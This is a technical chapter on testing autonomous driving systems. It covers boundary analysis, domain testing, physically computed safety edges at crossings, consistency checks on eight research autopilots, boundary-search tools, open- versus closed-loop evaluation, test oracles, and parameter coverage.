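The rules that shrink a domain need as much scrutiny as the bins. The altitude limit is based on how fast an aircraft can climb or descend, so it holds whatever the software does. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is less reliable, because it assumes the system will not steer them back together. A faulty network could tell a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft. A driving tester who leaves out cars that are pulling away similarly assumes that the ego vehicle will not accelerate after them.

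## Testing at boundaries when the driving policy is learned

A test frame gives ranges, and the tester chooses a point within each one. In boundary analysis, the tester chooses a point at the edge. The specification set the edges for Hamburg and Roman's login form, but a driving system has at least three kinds of boundary, and they rarely fall in the same place.

### Three kinds of boundary

The manufacturer sets the boundary of the ODD. ISO's definition of light rain ends at 2.5 mm an hour, but nothing physical changes for a car between 2.4 and 2.6 mm. The system's response should change at the boundary, so tests on either side check whether the car detects it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines the conditions a vehicle should handle by reference to its ODD, so whoever writes the ODD decides how much rain counts as heavy.

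The physical edge separates collisions the car could avoid from those it could not. It depends on distances, speeds and how hard the car can brake and accelerate. It is the only one of the three edges that a tester can calculate in advance, and only for simple cases.

The remaining boundary lies wherever the driving policy, which chooses the car's actions, switches from one action to another, such as from waiting to going. In a hand-written policy, the threshold for switching may be a number in the code, but nobody wrote a threshold into a learned policy, so the tester has to run the system to find where it switches.

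In one simulated experiment, all three kinds of limit can be measured as the width of a gap. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested 12 gaps between two parked cars, from 3.64 metres down to zero. The ego vehicle cannot physically fit through a gap narrower than its body, which is 1.84 metres wide. The researchers counted a gap as passable only if it was at least 2.30 metres wide, which allows for the mirrors and a margin on each side. This threshold is a convention, like the edge of an ODD. The policy's own limit is the width at which the driving agent stops attempting the gap.

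Bulat and colleagues describe that edge with two curves. The commitment curve gives the probability that the agent attempts the passage at each width, and the competence curve gives the probability that it gets through without contact. The boundary on each curve is the width where the probability crosses one half. Where commitment is high and competence is low, the agent keeps driving into gaps it can no longer clear.

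Seven agents each drove 12 times in total across the four widths that Bulat and colleagues had declared blocked, from 0 to 2.07 metres. A rule-based expert and two learned agents, TF++ and TFv6, stopped every time, and a third learned agent, HiP-AD, stopped 11 times. BridgeDrive and SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs. PlanT 2.0 stopped three times, made contact six times and drove through cleanly three times. All three clean passes were at 2.07 metres, where the car fits but the declared margin does not, so they count as errors only if the tester's boundary includes that margin. Bulat and colleagues leave such runs out of their summary score.

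A policy's boundary can also be inexact, so that at the same width the agent goes on some runs and not on others. The simulator does not reproduce a run exactly even when the tester fixes its random seed, so one run at each width is not enough. Even three runs can mislead, because at a width where an agent goes exactly half the time, all three will agree one time in four.

### Domain testing

If a tester can read a boundary from the code, a few tests can check it thoroughly. A program's conditions divide its inputs into domains, one for each path through the code, and a mistake in a condition shifts or tilts the border between two domains. Domain testing, the method White and Cohen present in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (1980), checks a border with ON points, which lie exactly on it, and OFF points, which lie a small distance ε to one side of it.

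Suppose a hand-written routine brakes whenever the gap in metres is no more than twice the closing speed in metres per second. On a graph of gap against speed, the border is a straight line. The tester picks two ON points, 10 metres at 5 m/s and 30 metres at 15 m/s, and an OFF point between them, 20.1 metres at 10 m/s. If the factor should have been 1.5, the routine wrongly brakes at both ON points. If it should have been 2.5, the routine fails to brake at the OFF point. If the correct line crosses the written one at an angle, the routine still gets at least one of the three points wrong, unless the error is smaller than ε.

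With N inputs, testing a straight border takes N ON points and one OFF point. Ten inputs therefore need 11 tests per border, while combining every choice in ten categories of five choices produces almost ten million frames. White, Cohen and Zeil (1981, reprinted in Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983, *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*) give a maximum of N + 3 tests for each condition on a path, which allows for conditions that test whether two values are equal.

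The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

1. An input that takes the wrong path does not produce the right output by coincidence.
2. The program does not lack a condition that it ought to have.
3. Each border comes from a single simple condition.
4. Neighbouring domains compute different functions.
5. The written border is straight, and so is the correct one.
6. The inputs are continuous.

A learned policy has no written conditions from which a tester could read the border, so the method could not be applied even if its assumptions held. The assumption that borders are straight would also be a problem. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so even the physical border is curved, and according to the 1981 paper, the number of tests for a curved border may become "inordinate". The assumption that no conditions are missing may fail too. A policy whose training included nothing like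 a mattress in the lane may have no border around mattresses, and tests along its existing borders would not reveal that.

### Calculating the physical edge at a crossing

Li and colleagues calculate the physical boundary for a conflict between the ego vehicle and one other car. The ego vehicle approaches a point where its route meets a road with priority. A car is arriving on that road at the speed limit, and another has stopped on the ego vehicle's route beyond the conflict point. These are the hardest conditions the rules of the road allow, since the arriving car may not go faster and the car ahead cannot go slower. The ego vehicle can either wait or cross first.

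Suppose, for example, that an ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres before the conflict point. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and the speed limit on the other road is 15 m/s. In the calculation below, both rates are constant and take effect at once.

1. To wait, the ego vehicle needs 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to stop. It has 20, so waiting is safe.
2. To cross first, it accelerates over the 20 metres and reaches √(10² + 2 × 2 × 20) = 13.42 m/s, which takes (13.42 − 10) / 2 = 1.71 seconds.
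3. In that time, the arriving car covers about 25.6 metres, so it must start at least that far from the conflict point.
4. From 13.42 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 180 / (2 × 6) = 15 metres to stop, so the stationary car must be at least 15 metres beyond the conflict point.

In the hardest case where crossing first is safe, the arriving car is therefore 25.6 metres away and the stationary car is 15 metres away. If either car is closer, the ego vehicle should wait.

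The arriving car needs two seconds to reach the conflict point from 30 metres away, and the ego vehicle gets there in two seconds without changing speed. When the arriving car is 30 metres away or farther, a pass shows little, because a car that ignored the other traffic would also have got there first. Crossing first requires a reaction only within a range 4.4 metres wide. If a tester placed the arriving car at random between 0 and 100 metres away, fewer than one test in 20 would fall within that range.

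The corner at 25.6 and 15 metres is slightly stricter than the physics requires, because the 15 metres assumes full acceleration all the way. With the arriving car at 28 metres, the ego vehicle could accelerate at about 0.8 m/s², reach the conflict point just in time at 11.4 m/s, and stop within 10.9 metres. The calculation also treats vehicles as points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows a car's acceleration and braking exactly, so they use the calculated corner as a guide and run tests around it.

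The method covers merging, changing lanes and crossing a junction, each with a single conflict. It works because the arriving car has priority and can keep its speed whatever the ego vehicle does. If other road users react to the ego vehicle, the tester has to predict how both they and the ego vehicle will behave. Li and colleagues say that computing a safe response to a general test case can be as complex as designing an autopilot.

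### Whether passing a hard case covers easier ones

A tester whose car passes at 25.6 and 15 metres would like to conclude that it also passes at 28 and 20. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard case implies passing all easier ones. One case is easier than another if every safe way of driving the harder case is also safe in the easier one. At the crossing, moving either car further away cannot make a safe manoeuvre unsafe, so the cases with more distance are easier. If the autopilot is rational, passing the test at the corner therefore implies passing every case in which both cars are further away. This is a one-directional form of the uniformity hypothesis, since a pass carries over to easier cases but not necessarily to harder ones.

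Li and colleagues checked this in simulation on eight open autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end, with learned networks that turn sensor data into driving. The table shows the share of test cases in which an autopilot had a safety failure despite having passed a harder case. "Failed throughout" means that the autopilot failed at every combination of distances, from every starting state tried, so it passed no hard case.

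| Autopilot | Merge with a yield sign | Lane change | Intersection with yield signs | Intersection with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | none | 3.9% | none | none |
| Autoware | none | failed throughout | none | none |
| Carla | none | failed from 2 of 4 starts | none | failed from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL | none | none | none | failed throughout |
| InterFuser | 1.7% | 3.8% | none | none |
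| MILE | none | failed throughout | none | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | 4.2% | failed throughout | none | failed throughout |
| LMDrive | 4.9% | failed throughout | failed throughout | failed throughout |

All four end-to-end systems failed some easier cases after passing harder ones, at rates from 1.7% to 7.3% depending on the type of scenario. Apollo was the only modular system to do so. The comparison between end-to-end and modular systems is limited, because a system that never completes a lane change cannot show this inconsistency in lane changes. LMDrive could show it in only one of the four scenario types.

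Apollo was also inconsistently cautious, waiting in 12.7% of merging cases even though it had gone ahead safely in a harder case. This unnecessary waiting does not cause a crash in the test, but it can disrupt traffic, and a tester who counts only collisions would miss it.

Learned driving policies sometimes behaved differently after small changes that should have made no difference. With one car approaching 35 metres from the merge point, LMDrive merged ahead of it. When Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both. They also cite earlier work in which autopilots passed a test but failed it after researchers rotated the whole layout on the map, keeping every distance and speed the same. A scenario description would normally put the original and rotated layouts in the same class.

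The most common failures were still near the boundary, where an autopilot went ahead when it should have waited. Every system did this in some merging cases, from 0.8% for Apollo to 31.5% for LGSVL. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight systems did so in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases. Boundary tests are therefore a good way to find faults in these systems, but passing one is much less useful as evidence about easier cases.

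These results come from open research systems in four types of simulated scenario, with a handful of starting states each. A company's own system may be more consistent, and the percentages don't measure how often such failures would happen on a road. Still, the results are enough reason to require evidence before treating tests at a learned system's limits as covering the easier cases.

### Whether a run covers the states it passes through

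A test of ordinary code covers every branch it executes. The driving equivalent would be for a successful run to cover every state the car passes through, so that a new test starting from any of those states would also succeed. Li and colleagues call an autopilot determinate if this holds. A determinate autopilot may still choose between different manoeuvres, as long as it continues consistently with the one it has chosen.

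When a car brakes at a constant rate, its remaining stopping distance depends only on its current speed. At 6 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 75 metres. After the first 12 metres it has slowed to 27.5 m/s and has 63 metres left, the same distance a car needs in a new test that starts at 27.5 m/s.

Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL behaved like this. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop a car that started at 27.5 m/s than one that had started at 30 m/s and already slowed to 27.5 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. If a tester had put an obstacle at the shortest distance at which the car starting at 30 m/s could stop in time, a car starting partway along the same curve would have hit it.

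At 27.5 m/s, a car covers 26 metres in slightly under a second, so some of the difference may come from a delay before the brakes take effect. In the longer run, they are already on. If so, adding brake pressure, or whatever else the system carries over from the previous second, to the state description would fix the problem. A leftover value caused the same problem in Wong's small program. In a driving system, the tester may not know which variables matter, and a learned policy may not have labels for them.

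All eight autopilots failed the corresponding check for acceleration. In one example, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 metres from the conflict point at 5.0 m/s, with another car arriving from 27.6 metres away, and crossed safely. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly those values, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the arriving car.

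A run in which the car handles an obstacle 63 metres ahead at 27.5 m/s therefore shows only that the system did so with a particular history. A tester who credited a simulated run with every state along its path would be assuming that history makes no difference, which was not true of these autopilots. The time-based coverage that de Gelder and colleagues calculated for their motorway recordings does not depend on this assumption, because it describes the recordings and not a system's performance.

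Li and colleagues also work out how much less testing a consistent autopilot would need. If it is rational, one test at the corner replaces all the easier distances. If it is also determinate, the tester only has to start from the greatest distance at which a manoeuvre begins. Starting speeds can then be grouped, provided that a car starting faster always arrives sooner, reaches the conflict point at a higher speed and takes longer to stop. In the crossing example, an ego vehicle that starts at 8 m/s needs two seconds to reach the conflict point, so the arriving car must be at least 30 metres away. One that starts at 10 m/s needs 15 metres to stop afterwards. For every starting speed from 8 to 10 m/s, it is therefore safe to cross if the arriving car is at least 30 metres away and there are at least 15 metres in which to stop.

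Some feasible cases fall outside this rectangle, such as a start at 10 m/s with the arriving car at 26 metres. Li and colleagues define coverage as the area the grouped tests account for divided by the whole area in which a safe crossing exists. Narrower speed groups raise coverage. With a group from 9 to 10 m/s, for example, the 30 metres falls to 27.7 metres. This is one of the few coverage measures for driving whose denominator comes from physics rather than from a list somebody drew up. It is valid only for autopilots that are both rational and determinate, and none of the eight meets both conditions.

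### Searching for the policy's edge

Testers can neither read nor calculate a learned policy's boundaries, so several methods search for them. The idea began with conventional software. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) introduced boundary value exploration for programs whose specification is incomplete or missing. The tester compares distances between inputs with distances between outputs. A boundary probably lies between two inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) automated such a search without using a specification and tried it on four programs. It started from the premise that testers have no clear and objective way to locate boundaries, even in ordinary software.

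Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, applied a related idea to driving. Their tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system succeeds on one and fails on the other. In the driving experiment, a neural network steered a simulated car along a two-lane road, and the test input was the shape of the road, which ten control points define. The search works like this:

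1. Generate random valid roads and keep 12 on which the car stays in its lane. These are the seeds.
2. Copy each seed to make a pair of identical roads, then move a control point on one of the two.
3. Simulate a drive on both roads. For each, record the smallest margin, which is half the lane width minus the car's distance from the centre of the lane. The margin is negative if the car left the lane.
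4. Multiply the two margins. A negative product means that the pair straddles the edge, and it receives the best score, −1. Otherwise, a smaller product is better. Margins of 0.8 and 0.1 metres score 0.08.
5. Give each pair a second score, which rises with its distance from the nearest pair already saved and falls with the distance between its own two roads. This spreads the search along the edge and keeps each pair tight.
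6. Save a straddling pair if it differs enough from every saved pair. If it is too similar to one of them, keep whichever of the two has its roads closer together.
7. Select the best pairs on both scores, move a control point on one road of each, and replace a few of the worst pairs with new ones made from the seeds. Repeat from step 3 for 100 rounds.

Each search involves about 1,200 new roads, not counting the replacements. Riccio and Tonella ran it on two versions of the steering network, one trained on a regular wavy road and 30 varied roads, and the other on the wavy road alone. They checked the roads at the edge against American guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (about 14 metres) at the car's speed of 15 mph. Almost all the edge roads for the well-trained network broke the guidelines, but many of those for the poorly trained network met them.

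A good system's policy edge lies outside the domain its makers declared, and DeepJanus shows whether it does. A companion experiment on handwritten digits was less reassuring. People still recognised 69 of the 90 images that the better classifier had got wrong, so its edge lay among inputs it should have handled. The driving experiment varied only the road. Every drive took place on a clear day with no other traffic, so the results do not show where the edge would lie in rain or behind a lorry.

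The number of saved pairs doesn't measure coverage either. It depends on how different the tester requires a new pair to be before the tool saves it. Nobody knows the full length of the edge, so there is no total to compare the number with.

Simulated drives are slow, so another group of methods runs fewer of them by using a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the result of a test without running it. The tester runs a few simulations, fits the surrogate to the results, then runs the next simulation where the predicted boundary is most uncertain. Many of these methods use a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the points already tested. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues used one in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) to locate the limit of an automated vehicle's performance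 as it approached a traffic jam.

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) tested drones that fly around obstacles. With a surrogate, 42% of the generated tests were critical, compared with about 10% from the random generator that had supplied its training data. But the surrogate's predictions transferred poorly to missions with different flight paths. A surrogate for driving tests would probably have similar trouble moving from one junction layout to another. The 42% also measures how hard the tests were rather than how much of the boundary they covered, so a search could reach it by finding the same part of the boundary repeatedly.

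### Many dimensions and irregular borders

With one parameter, a tester who has a passing value and a failing value can find the edge between them by testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the change and repeating. Ten tests narrow the edge to about a thousandth of the original interval. With two parameters, the edge is a line, and repeating the procedure at 20 values of the second parameter takes 200 tests. At 20 values for each added parameter, three parameters take 4,000 tests and ten take about 5 trillion.

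A surrogate needs far fewer tests than this because it uses each result to predict the results of nearby tests, but published demonstrations tend to be small. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) varied two inputs in a five-second simulation of 20 vehicles. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) illustrates its search in three dimensions, and holds the parameters constant throughout each scenario because the space would otherwise grow rapidly with the length of the run. According to *AutoODD* (2025), Gaussian-process searches are efficient near a boundary, but with many dimensions the model often rates several directions as equally promising, and the search can get stuck in one neighbourhood. The paper proposes having a language model suggest new kinds of scenario while the Gaussian process searches around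 the failures found so far.

An irregular edge is a different problem, and more computing power does not solve it. The halving procedure assumes that results change only once between the pass and the fail, so it finds only one edge even if there are three. Bulat and colleagues fit a curve that only rises or only falls, so they would get a single boundary even for an agent that went, stopped and went again as a corridor widened. A standard Gaussian process assumes that nearby points have similar results. These assumptions are all versions of the uniformity hypothesis, and the irrational failures of the eight autopilots are the kind of result that violates it. An isolated failure in an easy region can be far from any edge the search is following.

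A tester can look for such failures with relatively few random tests in the easy region. If 1.7% of cases fail, the lowest rate in Li and colleagues' results, about 175 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At 7.3%, about 40 are enough. The number of tests needed does not depend on the number of parameters or the shape of the edge, but it rises quickly as failures become rarer, reaching about 30,000 when one case in 10,000 fails.

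## Deciding whether a test run is valid and passed

Each test of FIND has one correct list of lines to print, so an oracle can compare the output with that list. A driving system produces a trajectory, the car's position and speed over time, and many trajectories can be acceptable. A careful driver who comes up behind a parked van might wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, or pull out early and pass slowly. Li and colleagues therefore define a successful run as one in which every state satisfies the tested conditions, such as no collision and no broken traffic rule, and the car finishes in a target state, such as beyond the junction.

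Each action a system takes changes its next input, so two systems that start the same test may face different situations a few seconds later. Before relying on a pass or fail result, the tester has to confirm that the run fairly represented the intended situation.

### Replaying a recorded drive

In an open-loop test, the system receives sensor data recorded during a human's drive. It plans a path, but its plan doesn't affect the recording. Testers often score the plan by its average distance from the human's path. Such tests are fast and repeatable, but any departure from that path counts as an error, even if the system only planned to give a parked van an extra metre of room.

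*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Among seven systems, UniAD had the smallest average distance from the human path (0.73 metres) but the second-lowest closed-loop driving score (37.72). Hydra-NeXt had a larger average distance (0.92 metres) and the highest driving score (65.89). If distance from the human path predicted driving quality, its rank correlation with the driving score would be close to −1. The paper reports −0.36, although the figures in its table give −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is reliably different from zero.

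A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a four-second plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and a few other properties. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score across eight systems. One of them, SafeDrive, still dropped from third place to fifth. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving, but SafeDrive had a higher progress score than the two systems that overtook it, so the cause is unclear. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating such scores as proxy evidence, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

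Replay is unfair in a different way if the tester lets the ego vehicle drive among the recorded traffic. Suppose a car followed the human driver at 20 m/s, 15 metres behind. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² where the human did not, the replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits it from behind after 3.2 seconds, whereas a real driver would have braked. The error can also favour the ego vehicle. If another driver slowed down to let the human merge, the replayed car slows down in the same place, even for an ego vehicle that would have forced its way in.

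Cameras add a further difficulty because the recording contains only the views from the human driver's path. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that NAVSIM's second version adds views rendered in advance near that path, but a model never sees a view produced by its own plan. A policy trained to copy human driving tends to make growing errors once it leaves the states the human visited, but it never leaves them in an open-loop test.

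*DriveE2E* (2025) compares three test setups that differ in what controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's sensor data comes from.

| Test | Other road users | Ego vehicle's sensor data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Follow the recording | Recorded | The ego vehicle's choices have no effect |
| Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Follow the recording | Simulated from its current position | Nobody reacts to the ego vehicle |
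| Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Follow a traffic model | Simulated from its current position | The traffic model may be unstable or unrealistic |

Closed-loop tests let errors accumulate and show how much progress a system loses by driving cautiously. In tests of driving through motorway roadworks, *WorkIng* (2026) found a trade-off between progress and safety that open-loop replay could not show, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. Reactive traffic also lets the follower in the example above brake, but the tester has to assume that the traffic model reacts as people would. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model with reactive traffic but tests it with replayed traffic, because a bad result with reactive traffic could come from either the ego vehicle or the traffic model.

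Replayed or scripted traffic is reasonable if the ego vehicle stays close to the recorded drive, or if the other vehicles have priority and don't need to react to the ego vehicle, as in Li and colleagues' crossings. To test merging into dense traffic, where drivers negotiate, the tester needs other vehicles that react to the ego vehicle, and has to validate the traffic model as well.

### Whether the intended event happened

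Suppose a tester expects the ego vehicle to drive at 20 m/s and scripts another car to cut in after five seconds, travelling at 15 m/s and 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's expected position. The ego vehicle would have to brake at 1.25 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it drives at 17 m/s instead, it is 15 metres further back when the other car cuts in, so the gap is 25 metres and braking at 0.08 m/s² is enough. The run passes and is still labelled "close cut-in", even though the other car did not cut in close to the ego vehicle.

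*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift. It proposes software that monitors the traffic throughout the run and keeps the intended event possible by changing the timing or route of the other vehicles, or by giving one vehicle's role to another. In the CARLA simulator, this produced the intended events more reliably than fixed scripts did. The method gives separate scores for whether the event occurred and how the ego vehicle handled it. Its designers still specify the traffic's behaviour by hand, which they expect will not scale to more complex scenarios.

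A tester can apply the same separation without such software by measuring the gap and closing speed that actually occurred and counting the run towards the matching test frame. Forcing the event also has a drawback, because if the other car closes up whenever the ego vehicle hangs back, cautious driving loses the benefit it would have on a road.

### Five kinds of oracle

A collision oracle fails a run if the ego vehicle touches anything. For example, agents failed Bulat and colleagues' narrowing-gap tests when they hit the parked cars. This oracle is easy to automate, but a car that never moves passes every test, and a car that misses a cyclist by two centimetres also passes. Counting collisions can also exaggerate the number of faults. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of the test generator DoppelTest in which 52 of 330 scenarios ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were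 distinct. The rest differed only in objects irrelevant to the ego vehicle's driving.

Checking traffic rules catches some dangerous driving that does not cause a collision. Engineers translate a rule into a condition that software can check at every moment, such as that the car must not cross the stop line while the light is red. According to Li and colleagues, most test methods check no rules or only simple ones like this. Checking who has priority at a junction requires information about the map and other vehicles' positions that simulators often do not provide in a usable form. A typical error is to fail a car for crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. The extended NAVSIM score reduces such errors by ignoring a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too, but this also excuses a system for copying a human who drove badly.

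Safety-distance measures grade how close a run came to a collision. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a conflict point and another arriving there. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash is the constant braking that would just prevent one, as in the earlier cut-in example. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the required braking is 2.5 m/s². Time to collision and required braking can both miss tailgating. If a car follows five metres behind another at the same 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the required braking is zero, even though the car has almost no chance of stopping in time if the one in front brakes hard.

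Another approach is to judge a collision by whether a competent human would have avoided it. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, refers to a "skilled and attentive human driver", and testers use a computer model of such a driver as the benchmark. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) tried four models of this driver and found significant differences in their performance. The choice of model can therefore change the verdict. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead with a closing speed of 12 m/s, and the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². Braking takes up 12 metres of the gap, which leaves 8 metres, or about 0.67 seconds, to react. If the ego vehicle crashes, it fails when the model driver reacts in half a second, because that driver would have avoided the collision, but the crash is excusable when the model driver takes a second.

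Metamorphic testing compares two runs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct trajectory. The tester makes a change that should not matter and checks that the verdict stays the same. For example, Li and colleagues cite work that rotates the map. An autopilot that passes on only one of the two versions has a fault somewhere. A system can pass this check and still drive badly, for example by hitting a cyclist whether the cyclist's jacket is red or blue.

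A tester can also easily mistake a change that matters for a harmless one. Mirroring a junction, unlike rotating it, swaps the side of the road on which the car should drive. Even when the relation is valid, a changed outcome may come from a fault in the simulator. *RECAST* (2026) kept the same planner and tested three movements of another car in scenes from Waymo recordings: cutting in, approaching head-on and standing still. The outcomes changed with the method used to draw the other car. A tester who saw only the changed outcomes might blame the planner for errors in the images. As with Bulat and colleagues' gaps, one run of each version is not enough, so the tester should compare failure rates over repeated runs.

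Benchmarks often combine several oracles into one score. The driving score that Wang and colleagues used multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without a violation. The score also depends on whether slow driving counts towards it. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 when it does and 73.86 under a version that reports speed separately and allows more time. Anyone who uses such a score as evidence also needs each oracle's verdict.

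### Passing without having done anything

A false acceptance is a pass that the system did not earn. Li and colleagues illustrate it with an ego vehicle that merges into a road with priority and never adjusts its speed to the traffic. Let x_e and v_e be its distance from the merge point and its speed, x_a and v_a the same quantities for an arriving car, and d the length of a critical zone on each side of the merge point. A collision is possible only if both cars are in the zone at once, which requires

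|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a

If both cars drive at the same speed, this simplifies to a difference in distance of at most 2d. With a zone of 5 metres on each side, the careless car avoids a collision whenever the two distances differ by more than 10 metres.

Suppose the ego vehicle starts 50 metres from the merge point, and the tester places the arriving car at random between 0 and 100 metres from the same point. A collision is possible only if the arriving car starts between 40 and 60 metres from it, so an ego vehicle that ignores all other traffic passes at least 80% of the tests. If a careful system passes 95%, most of its passes are in tests that the careless vehicle would also pass, and so are not evidence that it responds to traffic.

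Li and colleagues require each test to be one that the ego vehicle would fail if it kept its initial speed. A tester can easily check this by first running each test with a dummy that holds its speed. Tests that the dummy passes can still reveal a system that brakes for no reason, but they should not count as coverage of a conflict. For the same reason, Li and colleagues are sceptical of companies that report incidents per distance driven. A car can follow another along a motorway for hours without meeting a conflict, so the number of conflicts and their outcomes would be more informative.

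Unnecessary waiting like Apollo's can also produce false acceptances, so the definition of success should include reaching the target state. Setting a time limit for reaching it helps too.

### Failing when no car could have passed

A false rejection is a failure that the system was not to blame for. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when a car pulls out 15 metres ahead and stops across the lane, with traffic on one side and a wall on the other. Even if the ego vehicle reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the other car at 12.6 m/s, as would any vehicle with the same brakes.

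Generators that search for collisions often produce such cases because the search does not exclude them. Li and colleagues collected earlier analyses of who caused the accidents in several sets of simulated tests.

| Tests | Accidents | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
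| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

These figures concern who was to blame for an accident, not whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. Li and colleagues would not count a crash as a failure if another driver caused it by running a stop sign. Excluding such crashes is sensible if a test is meant to show whether the system handles the conditions its makers promised it would. But an attentive human avoids many crashes that others would have caused, and a tester who discards every such case will never learn whether the system can avoid them too.

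It is better to ask first whether any manoeuvre would have avoided the collision. In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for avoidable collisions by trying alternative versions of the planner with different settings. If any version avoids the collision, it was avoidable. If none does, a planner with a different design still might have, so the method cannot prove that a collision was unavoidable.

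For coverage, an impossible case is like the infeasible items in Wong's programs, and it should not lower the pass rate. It is still useful if the tester measures the severity of the impact. Braking from 20 to 12.6 m/s removes 60% of the car's kinetic energy, so a system that brakes at once does much better than one that doesn't brake.

### Covering decisions as well as situations

Even when a test suite includes every listed situation, parts of the decision process may not affect any result. Calò and colleagues worked with an industrial path planner that lists possible paths, calculates each path's cost as a weighted sum of several components, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The code that calculates the cost runs in every test, so it counts as covered, but in most tests many of the weights could have had other values without changing the chosen path.

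*A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) turned this observation into a criterion. The tester changes one weight and repeats the test. If the path changes, the test covers that weight. Suppose the cost of a path is its sideways shift in metres plus w times a measure of its closeness to a cyclist, with w = 1. Driving straight on has no shift and a closeness of 1, so it costs 1. Swerving has a shift of 2 and a closeness of 0.2, so it costs 2.2, and the planner drives straight on. Doubling w makes the costs 2 and 2.4, so the path stays the same. Tripling it makes them 3 and 2.6, so the planner swerves. The test therefore covers the weight if the tester triples it but not if the tester doubles it.

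The result also depends on what counts as a change. The 2019 paper compares paths point by point, by safety (the smallest distance the car keeps), or by comfort. The point-by-point comparison counts small differences that don't affect comfort, so it gives higher coverage but weaker evidence that the weight mattered.

*Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* (Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to all the parameters of a driving system, including decision thresholds. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes the simulation results. Because simulated runs vary, the researchers ran each version of the system several times and used statistics to decide whether a difference came from the parameter change or from chance. In experiments with the Autonomoose system, the criterion distinguished between scenarios,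 and heuristics kept the amount of computation manageable.

In *Targeting failures with scenario generation*, Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues (2021) suggest averaging the results of similar search-based tests of the path planner instead of repeating each test. This requires fewer simulations but relies on a form of the uniformity hypothesis.

Parameter coverage shows which settings influenced the driving, but not whether the influence was right. If tripling the weight for cyclists makes the car swerve, an oracle still has to determine whether the car should have swerved.

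*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) uses "behaviour coverage" to mean the variety of actions and positions of simulated pedestrians, rather than the behaviour of the car being tested. It explicitly ignores whether the car passed. In the experiment, a car drove along a straight 99-metre road while one to five pedestrians moved according to one of six methods. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

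Pedestrians who moved at random gave very high coverage, but with one pedestrian only 3.8% of their tests were interesting, compared with 16.0% for a learning method called Q-learning. Part of this contrast arose because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left successful methods less time to add new situations. Even so, the experiment shows that erratic movement can raise a coverage score without giving the car much to respond to.

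To cover the ego vehicle's outputs, a tester needs a list of responses as the coverage domain. The tester could start from the 21 behaviours that Shinde and colleagues propose and divide some of them into narrower responses, such as stopping for a pedestrian, slowing down, passing with more room or correctly carrying on. A response then counts as covered only if it occurred in a run where it was appropriate. Otherwise, a car that brakes hard on an empty road would cover hard braking.

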